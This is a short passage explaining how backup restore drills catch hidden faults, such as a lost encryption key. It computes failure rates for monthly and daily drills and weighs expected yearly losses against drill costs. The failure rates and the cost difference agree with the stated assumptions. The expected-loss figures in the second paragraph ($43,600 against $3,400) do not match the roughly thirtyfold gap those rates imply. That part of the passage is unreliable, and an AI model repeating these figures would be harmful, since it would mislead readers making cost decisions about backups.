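Drills also lower p, because they let staff find broken backups in time to fix them. Suppose that once a year a fault, such as a lost encryption key, makes every restore impossible, and only a drill reveals it. With monthly drills, the fault lasts about 15 days on average before staff find it, so restores would fail about 4.2% of the time. With daily drills, it lasts half a day on average, and restores would fail about 0.14% of the time.

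If this were the only cause of failed restores and staff fixed the fault as soon as they found it, the expected yearly loss would be about $43,600 with monthly drills and $3,400 with daily ones. At an invented price of $3 per automated drill, daily drills cost about $1,060 a year more than monthly ones and reduce the expected yearly loss by about $40,200.
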